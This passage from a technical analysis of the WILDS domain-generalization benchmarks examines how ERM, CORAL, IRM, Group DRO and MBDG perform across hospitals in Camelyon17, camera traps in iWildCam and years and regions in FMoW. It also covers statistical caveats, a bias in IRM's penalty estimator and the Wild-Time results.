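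$$\sqrt{\frac{6.4^2+7.7^2}{10}}\approx 3.2 .$$

CORAL's deficit is more than three times its standard error, so CORAL clearly did worse than ERM at this hospital. IRM's deficit is a little under twice its standard error, which suggests that IRM also did worse, but the gap could still be due to chance. The data give no evidence of a difference between Group DRO and ERM.

The order was reversed at the validation hospital, where CORAL and IRM both led ERM by 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.1. That lead is weak evidence, particularly since CORAL and IRM each had an extra setting, the penalty weight, that the team tuned on this same hospital. But a developer who chose among the four methods by validation accuracy would have picked CORAL or IRM, which scored between 6 and 11 points below ERM at the test hospital.

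As on most of the datasets, tuning selected the smallest available penalty weights, 0.1 for CORAL and 1 for IRM, yet CORAL still scored far below ERM. Sampling hospitals equally may have caused part of this gap, because they contribute different numbers of patches, but again no run separates the effect of sampling from that of the penalty.

Koh and colleagues also plotted validation accuracy against test accuracy for models that differed only in their random seed, and found that test accuracy varied far more. They attribute part of this difference to early stopping, which keeps the version of each model that did best at the validation hospital and so makes the validation scores more alike. Some of these models did well at both hospitals, but there was no reliable way to identify them from the training and validation data.

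### What a single test hospital can establish

The standard errors above reflect only the randomness of training. More seeds would shrink them but would not show how accuracy varies between hospitals, because there is only one test hospital.

ERM scored 84.9% at one unseen hospital and 70.3% at another, the test hospital. This 14.6-point gap is larger than any gap between methods at either hospital. The test hospital was also the visual outlier of the five, so 70.3% is probably a pessimistic estimate for a typical new hospital in the Netherlands. The 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides, and slides with large tumours supply more of them, so the number of independent cases is much smaller than the number of patches.

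The result shows that a model can be accurate at its training hospitals, hold up fairly well at a fourth and fail badly at a fifth, and that CORAL, tuned in this way, made the failure worse. It can't be used to rank the methods for hospitals in general, because their order differs between the only two unseen hospitals. Testing on each hospital in turn, as WILDS does with groups of countries in PovertyMap, would give five results instead of one. Koh and colleagues warn that evaluation at a single outside hospital may be insufficient.

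Hospitals elsewhere may also see older or sicker patients, or other subtypes of cancer, and data from five Dutch hospitals can't show how well a model would perform in those cases.

### One extra slide, and stain augmentation

In the mixed-to-test check, a small amount of data from the new hospital recovered much of the lost accuracy. Koh and colleagues moved one randomly chosen slide into training. It held about 6% of the test patches, or roughly 5,000, equal to less than 2% of the training set. On the nine remaining slides, ERM's accuracy rose from 71.0% (6.3) to 82.9% (9.8).

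The gain of 11.9 points has a standard error of about 3.7, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds. It rules out the explanation that the test hospital's patches are too hard to classify. It doesn't isolate the effect of colour, however, because the extra slide added a pathologist's labels as well as the hospital's stain. Results also varied more between runs, so adding a single slide did not make the models reliable.

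Pathology has its own remedies that need no data from the new hospital. Stain normalization converts all slides to a standard colouring. Stain augmentation randomly varies the colours during training so that the network can't rely on any particular shade. Koh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tellez and others in which specialized stain augmentation closed the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals on a similar dataset made from the same slides.

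That study trained its model on only one hospital and tested it on the others. Methods such as CORAL and IRM need at least two domains to compare, so they could not have been used there. Knowing in advance that stain colour varies, and roughly how, apparently made hospital labels unnecessary. The finding comes from a different version of the data, though, and Koh and colleagues describe such methods as reasonably effective "at least in some contexts".

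WILDS has two leaderboards for Camelyon17, one that prohibits colour-specific techniques and pretrained networks and one that allows them. The baseline scores belong with entries on the first. They measure whether a general method can learn the role of stain from three hospitals' data, which is harder than building a good tumour detector using everything pathologists already know.

### Learning the change between hospitals

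In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) tried to learn the colour changes from the data and then make the classifier invariant to them. Their method, MBDG, reached 94.8% accuracy at the Camelyon17 test hospital, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 over ten runs.

MBDG starts from the assumption that every hospital photographs the same kind of tissue through its own filter. A function $G(x,e)$ takes an image $x$ and returns the picture that hospital $e$ would have produced of the same tissue. The filter must not affect the diagnosis. If that holds, a good classifier should give the same answer for both versions, which leads to the problem

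$$\min_f\; R(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=f(G(x,e))\;\text{ for all images } x \text{ and hospitals } e,$$

where $R(f)$ is the ordinary average loss.

CORAL and IRM compare whole hospitals, which may differ in their patients as well as their dyes. MBDG compares two versions of a single patch, with the same tissue but a different appearance.

Nobody knows the true $G$, so Robey and colleagues approximated it with MUNIT, an existing image-translation network. MUNIT splits an image into its content and a short code for its style. Replacing the code with a random one produces an image with the same arrangement of cells but different colours and brightness.

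They also relaxed the constraint, since exact equality is hard to enforce. Let $D(f)$ be the average mismatch between the predictions for a patch and for its restyled version, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Training has to bring $D(f)$ below a small margin $\gamma$. At each step it lowers $R(f)+\lambda D(f)$ and then updates the penalty weight:

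$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(D(f)-\gamma)\}.$$

Suppose the classifier gives a patch a 90% chance of tumour and the restyled patch only 60%, a mismatch of about 0.23. The group's DomainBed experiments used a default margin of 0.025 and a default step size $\eta$ of 0.05. With those values, the weight $\lambda$ rises by about 0.01 per step while the mismatch stays that large. If the second prediction rises to 85%, the mismatch drops to about 0.01, which is below the margin, so $\lambda$ starts to fall. CORAL and IRM instead keep their weight fixed throughout training.

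The approach can go wrong if the learned $G$ changes something that matters for the diagnosis. If MUNIT altered the size or density of the nuclei along with their colour, the constraint would train the classifier to ignore real signs of cancer. The high accuracy suggests that this was not a serious problem on Camelyon17.

Robey and colleagues also checked how much classifiers' predictions changed when MUNIT restyled the training patches. The predictions of ERM and IRM changed much more than MBDG's. Although IRM had domain labels and a penalty meant to produce invariance, it did not become invariant to the changes that MUNIT had learned.

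### Is the comparison fair?

Robey and colleagues trained MUNIT only on images from the training hospitals, so the method used no test images at that stage. They also chose their settings using the same validation hospital as WILDS.

MBDG's 94.8% is reported alongside 73.3% (9.9) for ERM, 60.9% (15.3) for IRM and 59.2% (15.1) for CORAL. Robey and colleagues copied these baseline figures from an early version of the WILDS paper and did not rerun the methods, reasoning that they had used the same network, optimizer and hyperparameter search. The later WILDS paper reports 70.3% for ERM, using a different optimizer and smaller batches than MBDG. Neither ERM figure therefore provides a side-by-side comparison with MBDG in one codebase. Still, a difference in optimizer seems unlikely to explain both a gap of more than 20 points and the near disappearance of variation between seeds.

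It is less clear which part of MBDG produces the gain. In one experiment on Camelyon17, Robey and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced MUNIT with ordinary random changes to the images, such as to their colour, brightness or contrast. They report that these versions also performed strongly, though MUNIT gave the best accuracy. Much of the gain may therefore come simply from varying the colours, as stain augmentation does.

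The natural control would be ERM trained on the restyled images without the constraint, which the paper reports for Colored MNIST but not for Camelyon17. Averaged over the three Colored MNIST environments, ERM scored 36.7%, ERM with restyled images 48.3% and full MBDG 68.5%. The constraint clearly helped there, but whether it helps as much on tissue slides is unknown.

The practical version of MBDG also doesn't use hospital labels in training. MUNIT learns from all the training images pooled together, and the restyling draws its codes at random. The labels only separate the training, validation and test data, as they do for ERM. So even if the 94.8% result holds up exactly, it shows that invariance to the right changes is valuable, but not that domain labels are a good way to find those changes.

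MBDG's advantage was also much smaller on FMoW, where hospital-style colour changes were not the main issue. Robey and colleagues did rerun the baselines there, and MBDG scored 52.3% against 51.3% for ERM. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents MBDG again and describes its medical-imaging results as state of the art, but it is not an independent replication because Robey invented the method.

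### Do newer pathology models still recognize the hospital?

The baseline networks learned from Camelyon17 alone. Many pathology researchers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from many slides. A small classifier then makes the diagnosis from those features. Studies from 2025 found that the features still strongly reflect which hospital a slide came from, despite the more varied training slides.

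De Jong and colleagues introduced a robustness index in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). For each image, they find the 50 images with the most similar features. The index is the number of these neighbours that show the same type of cancer divided by the number that come from the same medical centre. If 30 shared the cancer type and 40 shared the centre, the index would be 0.75. A value above one means that the features reflect cancer type more than medical centre.

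Only one model, Virchow2, scored above one. All the models strongly represented the medical centre, and maps of their features showed clearer clusters by centre than by tissue or cancer type. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, the study covered ten models, and the features of all but one predicted the centre with 93–99% accuracy.

This information may not affect a diagnosis, because a classifier can give no weight to features that identify the hospital. But De Jong and colleagues did find signs of an effect on predictions. When a prediction based on similar images was wrong, the misleading images tended to come from the same centre as the image being classified. The risk is greatest when one hospital supplies most of the examples of a disease, because a model can then use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Camelyon17's balanced classes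 remove that shortcut, so its test would not expose a model that relies on it.

*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measured how tightly the slides from each centre cluster together. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Kömen and colleagues examined 20 models and found none fully robust. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). Combining stain normalization with a statistical correction of the features did not remove the drops in performance between centres.

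This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that stain is the whole problem. Normalization may work less well than the augmentation in the Tellez study, or correcting a finished model may be harder than training one properly from the start. But slides from different hospitals also differ in more than colour. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026) lists scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocols alongside staining. It describes further training of ten foundation models to make them more robust, including Virchow2 and UNI2-h, the two that came out best in de Jong and colleagues' comparison. It tests them on PathoROB, a benchmark that includes CAMELYON slides and draws on 34 medical centres, whereas the WILDS scores depend on a single hospital.

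## Camera traps as domains in iWildCam

iWildCam has 323 camera traps and 182 classes, compared with five hospitals and two equally common classes in Camelyon17. Most of the cameras photograph only a few classes. Ecologists typically train a species classifier on photographs from existing cameras and then use it at new ones.

The Wildlife Conservation Society collected the 203,029 photographs in several countries. Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the OOD sets at random, then divided most of the remaining cameras' photographs by date.

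| Part of the data | Cameras | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| ID validation | Training cameras, other days | 7,314 |
| ID test | Training cameras, other days | 8,154 |
| OOD validation | 32 new cameras | 14,961 |
| OOD test | 48 new cameras | 42,791 |

A camera trap takes a burst of photographs each time something sets it off. The team kept each burst within one split, so the ID test set has none of the near-copies of training images that overlapping patches create in Camelyon17.

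A camera's identity reflects differences in background, vegetation, viewing angle, lighting and colour, and in which animals pass by and how often. The number of photographs per camera also varies, from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194 and a mean of about 630, so a minority of busy cameras supplies most of the data.

The classes are just as uneven. About a third of the photographs are empty. The most common animals are the ocellated turkey (8%), the great curassow (6%) and the impala (4%). The ten largest of the 182 classes, including "empty", make up about 69% of the data.

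Some labels are wrong in a predictable way because some ecologists give every frame in a burst the same label, including frames taken after the animal has left, while others label frame by frame. These errors limit the score any model can reach, but Koh and colleagues note that they affect familiar and new cameras equally, so they shouldn't account for the drop in performance on new cameras.

### Why the score is macro F1

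With classes this uneven, a model can be accurate on average without recognizing a single rare species, and rare species are often the ones that ecologists most need to monitor. Macro F1 prevents common classes from dominating the score. For each class, let $TP$ be the number of photographs that the model correctly assigns to it, $FP$ the number it wrongly assigns to it, and $FN$ the number it misses. The F1 score of the class is

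$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over the classes.

Suppose a test set has 90 photographs of impalas and 10 of duikers. Model A labels every animal an impala. Model B correctly labels 8 of the 10 duikers but mislabels 10 impalas as duikers.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, impala | F1, duiker | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
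| B | 88.0 | 93.0 | 57.1 | 75.1 |

Model B is slightly less accurate, but its macro F1 is almost 28 points higher because it can recognize both animals.

The metric makes comparisons less reliable because a few lucky or unlucky predictions on a species with only three test photographs can move the average. If all 182 classes occurred in the test set, raising the F1 of one class from 0 to 1 would add 0.55 points. With fewer classes, it would add more.

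Macro F1 also averages over only the classes that occur in the split, which differ between sets of cameras. ERM's macro F1 was higher on the validation cameras than on the test cameras (37.4 against 31.0), but its accuracy was lower (62.7% against 71.6%). Koh and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy difference to the smaller share of empty photographs in the validation set. Both sets of cameras were selected at random, so these gaps show how much a result can depend on which cameras are in the test set.

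### The baseline scores

The team trained each method three times, starting from a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tried ordinary training with every class given equal total weight. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Method | Macro F1, ID test | Macro F1, OOD validation | Macro F1, OOD test | Accuracy, OOD test |
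|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0 (1.4) | 37.4 (1.7) | 31.0 (1.3) | 71.6 (2.5) |
| CORAL | 43.5 (3.5) | 37.0 (1.2) | 32.8 (0.1) | 73.3 (4.3) |
| IRM | 22.4 (7.7) | 20.2 (7.6) | 15.1 (4.9) | 59.8 (3.7) |
| Group DRO | 37.5 (1.7) | 26.3 (0.2) | 23.9 (2.1) | 72.7 (2.0) |
| Equal class weights | 42.2 (1.4) | 30.9 (0.3) | 26.2 (1.4) | 68.8 (1.6) |

ERM's macro F1 is 16 points lower on new cameras than on familiar ones, but its accuracy is only about four points lower. The change of camera therefore seems to reduce performance mainly on the rarer species, although the two test sets also contain different mixtures of classes.

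Group DRO was about as accurate as ERM at new cameras, but its macro F1 was seven points lower, so it too must have done worse on less common species. It may have put much of its training weight on cameras with many wrong labels.

Equal class weights lowered the score by almost five points, even though the score counts all classes equally. On CivilComments, by contrast, equal sampling had produced the whole gain over ERM. The results may differ because toxic comments, though a minority, are still plentiful, whereas a rare species may appear in only a few photographs from one or two cameras. Repeating those photographs gives the network more chances to memorize them without showing it the animal anywhere else.

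IRM did badly at both familiar and new cameras, so it did not trade accuracy at the first for stability at the second. Its macro F1 on test photographs from the training cameras was less than half of ERM's. The models failed to learn the basic task well, which points to a problem in training.

### How much CORAL's lead is worth

The standard error of CORAL's 1.8-point lead over ERM at the test cameras, calculated as for Camelyon17, is about 0.75 points, but this may be too low. The calculation uses CORAL's standard deviation of 0.1, and three runs are too few to estimate a spread reliably. The same runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 at the validation cameras and 3.5 on the ID test. If CORAL's true spread at the test cameras is similar to ERM's, the standard error is about 1.1, and the lead, which looks fairly solid at 0.75, could easily be due to chance.

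The other columns give little evidence of a real advantage. CORAL matched ERM on the validation cameras and scored 3.5 points lower on the ID test. Its score dropped less from familiar to new cameras (10.7 points, versus 16.0 for ERM), but about two-thirds of that difference comes from its lower score at familiar cameras.

A later experiment showed that ERM's score could change by as much as CORAL's lead without any change to the training method. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (*Improving Baselines in the Wild*, 2021) reran ERM with the official code but evaluated it on the validation cameras every 1,000 training steps, instead of once per epoch (one pass through the training set, or about 8,100 steps). Evaluating only once per epoch could miss a good version of the model in between.

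When they kept the version with the best validation macro F1, as WILDS does, ERM averaged 32.1 (1.2) at the test cameras, 0.7 points behind CORAL's published score. One of the three runs reached 33.8. When they instead kept the version with the best validation accuracy, the same runs averaged 28.7 (2.0). The choice of selection metric alone therefore changed ERM's average by 3.4 points, nearly twice CORAL's published lead over ERM.

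A two-point gap on iWildCam is therefore weak evidence that one method is better unless both used the same selection procedure. ERM and CORAL may still differ, because Irie and colleagues did not rerun CORAL, and more frequent checks might have raised its score too.

An improvement on the validation cameras may not carry over to the cameras where a developer will use the model. Models chosen by validation accuracy were 2.5 points more accurate on the validation cameras than models chosen by macro F1 (66.6% against 64.1%), but they were no more accurate on the test cameras (68.6% against 69.0%). Irie and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, since the validation and test cameras are also out-of-distribution relative to each other.

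### Two cameras at a time

CORAL and IRM are meant to find what is stable across 243 training cameras, but each training step compares only two, because the batch size for iWildCam is 16 and the WILDS default is eight examples per domain. Meerkat, a software library that copies its defaults from the WILDS repository, lists the same batch size and two groups per batch, as does the sample code in WILDS's *Get started* guide.

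There are 29,403 possible pairs of training cameras. Twelve epochs of training contain about 97,000 steps, so each pair appears together in only three or four steps, with eight photographs from each camera each time.

The loader picks cameras with equal probability, so each camera supplies about 530 photographs per epoch. A photograph from a camera with only ten appears about 53 times per epoch, while one from a camera with 5,000 appears on average about once every nine epochs.

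Small samples also distort CORAL's penalty. Two samples of eight photographs will have different average features even if both come from the same camera. If $\hat\mu_d$ is the average over eight independently drawn photographs from camera $d$, then the expected squared distance between two cameras' averages is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_d-\hat\mu_{d'}\|^2=\|\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\|^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}C_d+\operatorname{tr}C_{d'}}{8},$$

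where $\operatorname{tr}C_d$ is the total variance of the features at camera $d$. The first term is the difference that CORAL is meant to reduce. The second remains even when the cameras match perfectly, and the network can lower it by making all its features vary less, including those that distinguish species. The covariance part of the penalty has a similar problem. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, and eight photographs can show variation in at most seven independent directions.

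Even a statistically significant lead for CORAL would therefore not be clear evidence for alignment, because it could come from the equal sampling of cameras or from the general pressure on features to vary less. According to the settings in Meerkat, the WILDS team chose a weight of 10 for CORAL's penalty. This was the largest of the three values they tried, so a heavier penalty might have scored better.

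### How IRM's penalty can become negative

Koh and colleagues suspected that IRM's collapse came from how the code estimates its penalty. The exact penalty for camera $d$ is $g_d^2$, where $g_d$ is the gradient from the IRMv1 formula, averaged over all the camera's training photographs. Each training step uses only a few of those photographs, and squaring their average gradient would tend to overestimate the penalty, because random errors in either direction become positive when squared.

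The usual remedy is to divide the sample into two halves, compute the average gradient in each, and multiply the two averages:

$$\widehat{g_d^2}=\hat g_1\,\hat g_2 .$$

Marr Lab's software documentation page *Trainer IRM* describes this estimate as unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. A single estimate can still be negative, even though a square can't, because one half may have a positive average and the other a negative one. If the two halves are independent, overestimates and underestimates balance out over many steps, so this does no lasting harm.

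Suppose a camera has four photographs, with gradients of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Their average is zero, so the correct penalty is zero. Each step uses two photographs, one for each half.

1. If the code draws with replacement, the second photograph is equally likely to have either sign, whatever the first one was. The product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and its average is zero, as it should be.
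2. If the code draws without replacement, the first photograph is no longer available for the second half. After a +1, one +1 and two −1s remain. The signs therefore match only a third of the time.
3. The average product is then $\tfrac13(+1)+\tfrac23(-1)=-\tfrac13$, so the estimated penalty is negative on average although the true one is zero.

For a camera with $N_d$ photographs whose gradients have variance $\sigma_d^2$, the average estimate without replacement is

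$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g_1\hat g_2\big]=g_d^2-\frac{\sigma_d^2}{N_d-1}.$$

In the example, $\sigma_d^2=1$ and $N_d=4$, which gives the same $-\tfrac13$. The size of the halves doesn't matter. Since training lowers the total objective, the second term rewards the network for making gradients more scattered within a camera that has few photographs, which has nothing to do with finding features that are stable across cameras.

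The bias depends strongly on how many photographs a camera has. It is $\sigma_d^2/8$ for a camera with nine photographs and $\sigma_d^2/193$ for one with 194, the median. Cameras with few photographs still matter because the loader picks them as often as those with many. The data loader in the software package MillionTrees has the same options as the one in WILDS, and it draws without replacement only if a domain has more examples than the batch takes from it. If the WILDS loader works the same way, the bias is largest for cameras with nine or slightly more photographs and absent for those with eight or fewer.

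The bias probably does not explain the whole collapse. IRM did even worse relative to ERM on RxRx1, where every experimental batch contains more than a thousand images and the bias would be tiny. Noise may be a more general cause. When the true gradient is zero, an estimate from two halves of four photographs is typically off by about $\sigma_d^2/4$, which is larger than the bias for any camera with nine or more photographs. Unlike the bias, this noise cancels over many steps, but it can still disrupt training. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation*, a later study of IRM and its successors, also concluded that earlier work had overlooked the effect of batch size.

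Koh and colleagues presented their explanation only as a suspicion that needed further investigation. Rerunning IRM on iWildCam twice, once sampling with replacement and once with larger samples from each camera, would test it directly. If the score recovered only with the larger samples, noise would be the more likely cause.

### What a camera label can't separate

Even with larger batches and a better estimator, the camera labels would pose a problem, because knowing which camera took a photograph greatly narrows down its possible classes. Irie and colleagues counted the classes at each of the 323 cameras and found that half the cameras have fewer than five of the 182 classes, three-quarters have no more than about ten, and none has more than 24.

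Some background features are useless for identifying animals at a new camera. A network may learn to associate a particular fallen tree with ocellated turkeys, but the next camera will not have that tree in view. Other features remain useful, such as open savanna, which makes an impala more likely than a Central American agouti at any camera in that kind of habitat. Both kinds of feature can differ between cameras, and the camera label does not distinguish the differences a network should ignore from those it should use.

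Domain alignment with CORAL also fails to separate species features from background features, because it penalizes both, including features that detect something as useful as zebra stripes. Each camera records so few species that the two cameras in a batch may have none in common, and matching their features then makes different animals look alike to the classifier.

IRM can run into trouble too, because the same feature may imply different labels at different cameras. A blurred brown shape may be an impala at one camera and an agouti at another. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, that requiring exact invariance across more domains can leave less information about the label.

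Irie and colleagues suggested that the link between cameras and species could be a problem for methods that group data by domain, but they did not test whether it explains the weak results. Koh and colleagues had expected that methods could exploit this link, using the camera labels to factor out both the repeated backgrounds and the animals usually seen at each location.

Camera-trap specialists can also remove much of the background with MegaDetector, a separately trained detector that draws a box around each animal so that a classifier can work on the cropped image. This needs no camera labels and typically improves species classification. Koh and colleagues left MegaDetector out of their baselines because its training data are not public, which makes controlled experiments difficult, and because boxes cost more to annotate than species names.

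Another approach keeps and uses information about the camera. Koh and colleagues cite work by Beery and others on a model with a memory bank for each camera. To classify a new photograph, the model can use what that camera recorded earlier, including its usual background and animals. This improved recognition at fixed cameras, but it requires earlier photographs from the same camera, which the standard iWildCam task doesn't provide.

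## Years and world regions as domains in FMoW

The satellite images in FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World, measure 224 × 224 pixels and come from more than 200 countries. A model must classify each image as one of 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. Years serve as domains and, unlike hospitals or cameras, have a natural order.

| Part of the data | Years | Images |
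|---|---|---|
| Training | 2002–2013 | 76,863 |
| ID validation | 2002–2013 | 11,483 |
| ID test | 2002–2013 | 11,327 |
| OOD validation | 2013–2016 | 19,915 |
| OOD test | 2016–2018 | 22,108 |

Each range ends at the start of its last year, so the OOD test images date from 2016 and 2017. The training, validation and test images show different places, so a model can't score well by memorizing places.

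The official score is the lowest accuracy among five world regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. Africa and Oceania have far fewer images than the others.

### Year domains and a regional score

Koh and colleagues gave CORAL, IRM and Group DRO the year of each image as its domain. The region, which decides the official score, does not appear in any of the three objectives. The loss for a year $t$ mixes all the regions,

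$$R_t=\sum_r \pi_{r,t}\,R_{r,t},$$

where $\pi_{r,t}$ is the share of that year's images that come from region $r$, and $R_{r,t}$ is the loss on them. Suppose Africa supplies 5% of a year's images. If the loss on those images doubles from 1 to 2, the year's loss rises by only 0.05, so Group DRO barely changes the year's weight. CORAL and IRM have the same limitation. Two years can have identical feature means and covariances, and the same best classifier, while the model does badly on Africa in both.

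| Method | Average, ID test | Average, OOD test | Worst region, ID test | Worst region, OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.7 (0.7) | 53.0 (0.6) | 58.3 (0.9) | 32.3 (1.3) |
| CORAL | 57.2 (0.9) | 50.5 (0.4) | 55.0 (1.0) | 31.7 (1.2) |
| IRM | 57.7 (0.1) | 50.8 (0.1) | 56.0 (0.3) | 30.0 (1.4) |
| Group DRO | 59.4 (0.1) | 52.1 (0.5) | 57.8 (0.6) | 30.8 (0.8) |

In the worst region, CORAL trails ERM by 0.6 points, which is less than the standard error of that difference (about 1.0), and IRM trails it by 2.3 points, about twice its standard error. The evidence is clearer for average accuracy on the OOD test set, where CORAL trails ERM by 2.5 points and IRM trails it by 2.2, both more than six standard errors.

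The mismatch between years and regions may explain why the year labels didn't improve results for the worst region. It can't explain the average scores, because the labels mark years and those scores measure how well a model performs on later years. All four methods lost between 6.7 and 7.3 points from the ID to the OOD test set. CORAL and IRM scored at least two points below ERM on the ID test set and trailed it by about as much on the OOD test set, so they were less accurate than ERM and no more stable over time.

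### The fall in Africa

The drop in the official score comes from one region. The table shows ERM's accuracy in each.

| Region | ID test | OOD test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |

The other three methods lost 37.5 to 39.7 points in Africa. A shortage of images does not fully explain this, because Oceania also has few images but had the highest OOD accuracy. Koh and colleagues suspect that infrastructure in Oceania resembles that of regions with plenty of data, while Africa is more distinct and may have changed more between 2002 and 2018. ERM's worst-region accuracy was still 48.9% on the validation images from 2013 to 2015, so it was hard to predict from the data used to choose models how far it would fall.

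Africa was one of the two easiest regions before 2013, so using regions as domains might not have helped there. With region labels, Group DRO would probably have concentrated on Europe and Asia, where accuracy was lowest, and given Africa less weight. Grouping by both year and region would let a method compare Africa in 2005 with Africa in 2012, but it would split the training data into 55 groups, many of them small. Koh and colleagues report scores only for year domains.

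In the mixed-to-test comparison, half the training images came from 2013–2018. This raised ERM's worst-region accuracy to 48.6% and its average accuracy on the OOD test set from 53.0% to 57.4%. Average accuracy on the earlier years hardly changed (59.7% against 59.0%), so one network can handle both periods. The very large regional gap therefore appears only when time also shifts, although the worst region still trails the average by 8.8 points in the mixed comparison.

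Label shift may explain part of the fall. Images from Africa show far fewer recreational facilities and many more single-unit homes than images from elsewhere. A change in the mix of labels can lower accuracy a great deal by itself. For example, if a model gets 85% of one class right and 25% of another, its overall accuracy is 67% when the easier class makes up 70% of the images. When that class makes up only 20%, overall accuracy drops to 37%, even though accuracy on each class is unchanged.

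But a fixed difference between Africa and other regions can't explain a fall over time, so Africa's own label mix would have to change. Koh and colleagues found no comparably large label shift between the earlier and later images as a whole, but so few of the images are from Africa that this comparison could miss a change there.

Accuracy declined gradually over time, which suggests causes other than the new WorldView-3 satellite sensor. The sensor came into use in 2014, so no training year contains its images. If it were the cause, accuracy should have dropped abruptly when it arrived. By 2017, ERM's average accuracy was 48.1%.

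### What a year label leaves out

WILDS supplies a timestamp and coordinates for every image, but the baselines used only coarser labels. Year labels discard the order of the years. CORAL, for example, pushes the features of images from 2002 and 2012 to match as closely as those from 2011 and 2012. Renaming the years at random would leave all three objectives unchanged, so none of the methods can learn that a feature has been getting steadily less reliable.

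The boundaries between years are also arbitrary, since they put images from 31 December and 1 January in different domains. Images from January and July of the same year share a domain, so the labels don't capture any seasonal pattern. WILDS also treats each image as a separate example, whereas the original dataset let a model use a series of images of the same place.

Koh and colleagues hoped that later methods would use this information. If roads and buildings change gradually, a method might track that change over a longer period. It might also use the coordinates to transfer knowledge between places that are close together or have similar economies.

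The years also differ greatly in size. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of shifts over time that reuses FMoW, lists 1,338 training images for 2007 and 21,404 for 2012. The last three training years supply 74% of the images. Sampling years with equal probability, as the WILDS loader does by default, reduces their share to 27% and moves training away from the years closest to the test period. This may have hurt CORAL and IRM, but it probably does not fully explain their results, because Group DRO starts from the same equal weights and lost less than a point of average accuracy.

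### What past years can promise about future ones

A feature can have the same relation to the label in all 11 training years, and so incur no IRM penalty, but stop predicting the label reliably once builders adopt a new roofing material. A relation that was stable through 2012 will still hold in 2016 only if the conditions that kept it stable persist.

A feature whose agreement with the label changes steadily poses a different problem. In the earlier IRM example, a model that multiplies one feature by $a$ has a loss of $a^2-2am+1$, where $m$ measures how well the feature agrees with the label. Suppose $m$ falls by 0.05 a year, from 0.90 in 2002 to 0.40 in 2012. The table compares five ways of choosing $a$ under two possible futures.

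| Rule | $a$ | Loss in 2017 if the decline continues ($m=0.15$) | Loss in 2017 if the feature recovers ($m=0.65$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, all years equally large | 0.65 | 1.23 | 0.58 |
| ERM, FMoW's actual year sizes | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Fit the latest year only | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Extend the trend to 2017 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Drop the feature, as a heavy IRM penalty would | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

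If the decline continues, dropping the feature works better than ERM, and extending the trend works slightly better still. If the feature recovers, ERM does best and dropping the feature does worst. The training data are identical in both cases, so they provide no basis for choosing among the rules.

### Time windows in Wild-Time

Wild-Time, by Yao and colleagues, removes the mismatch between FMoW's domains and its score by measuring a model's average accuracy over the test years and its accuracy in the worst year, regardless of region. If that mismatch had been the main obstacle for the invariance methods, they should do better on Wild-Time.

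Yao and colleagues' Wild-Time benchmark has five datasets and six tasks. Consecutive years may not differ at all, so a single year may not make a useful domain, and they group years into overlapping windows. For $T$ years and windows of length $L$, this gives $T-L+1$ domains, such as 2002–2004 and 2003–2005. They call the adapted methods CORAL-T, IRM-T and GroupDRO-T.

The table shows average scores over three runs. All are accuracies except the mortality score, which is the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks patients who die above those who survive.

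| Task | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | CORAL-T, OOD | IRM-T, OOD | GroupDRO-T, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from US school portraits (Yearbook) | 98.0 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 77.1 |
| Land use (FMoW) | 58.1 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 56.1 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Topic of a news headline (HuffPost) | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
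| Subject of a paper from its title (arXiv) | 53.8 | 45.9 | 42.3 | 35.8 | 39.1 |

ERM has the higher OOD score in 14 of the 18 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions are on the mortality task, where all the adapted methods beat ERM. But ERM's standard deviation on that task is 9.0, so its average has a standard error of more than five points, which is about the size of CORAL-T's lead over ERM.

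On FMoW, scoring by year did not help the invariance methods. IRM-T trails ERM by nine points and GroupDRO-T by ten. The main reason seems more likely to be something in the training procedure than the penalty, because eight methods with little in common all scored between 43.9% and 45.0%: these two, four that update the model one period at a time, and two that first learn image features without labels.

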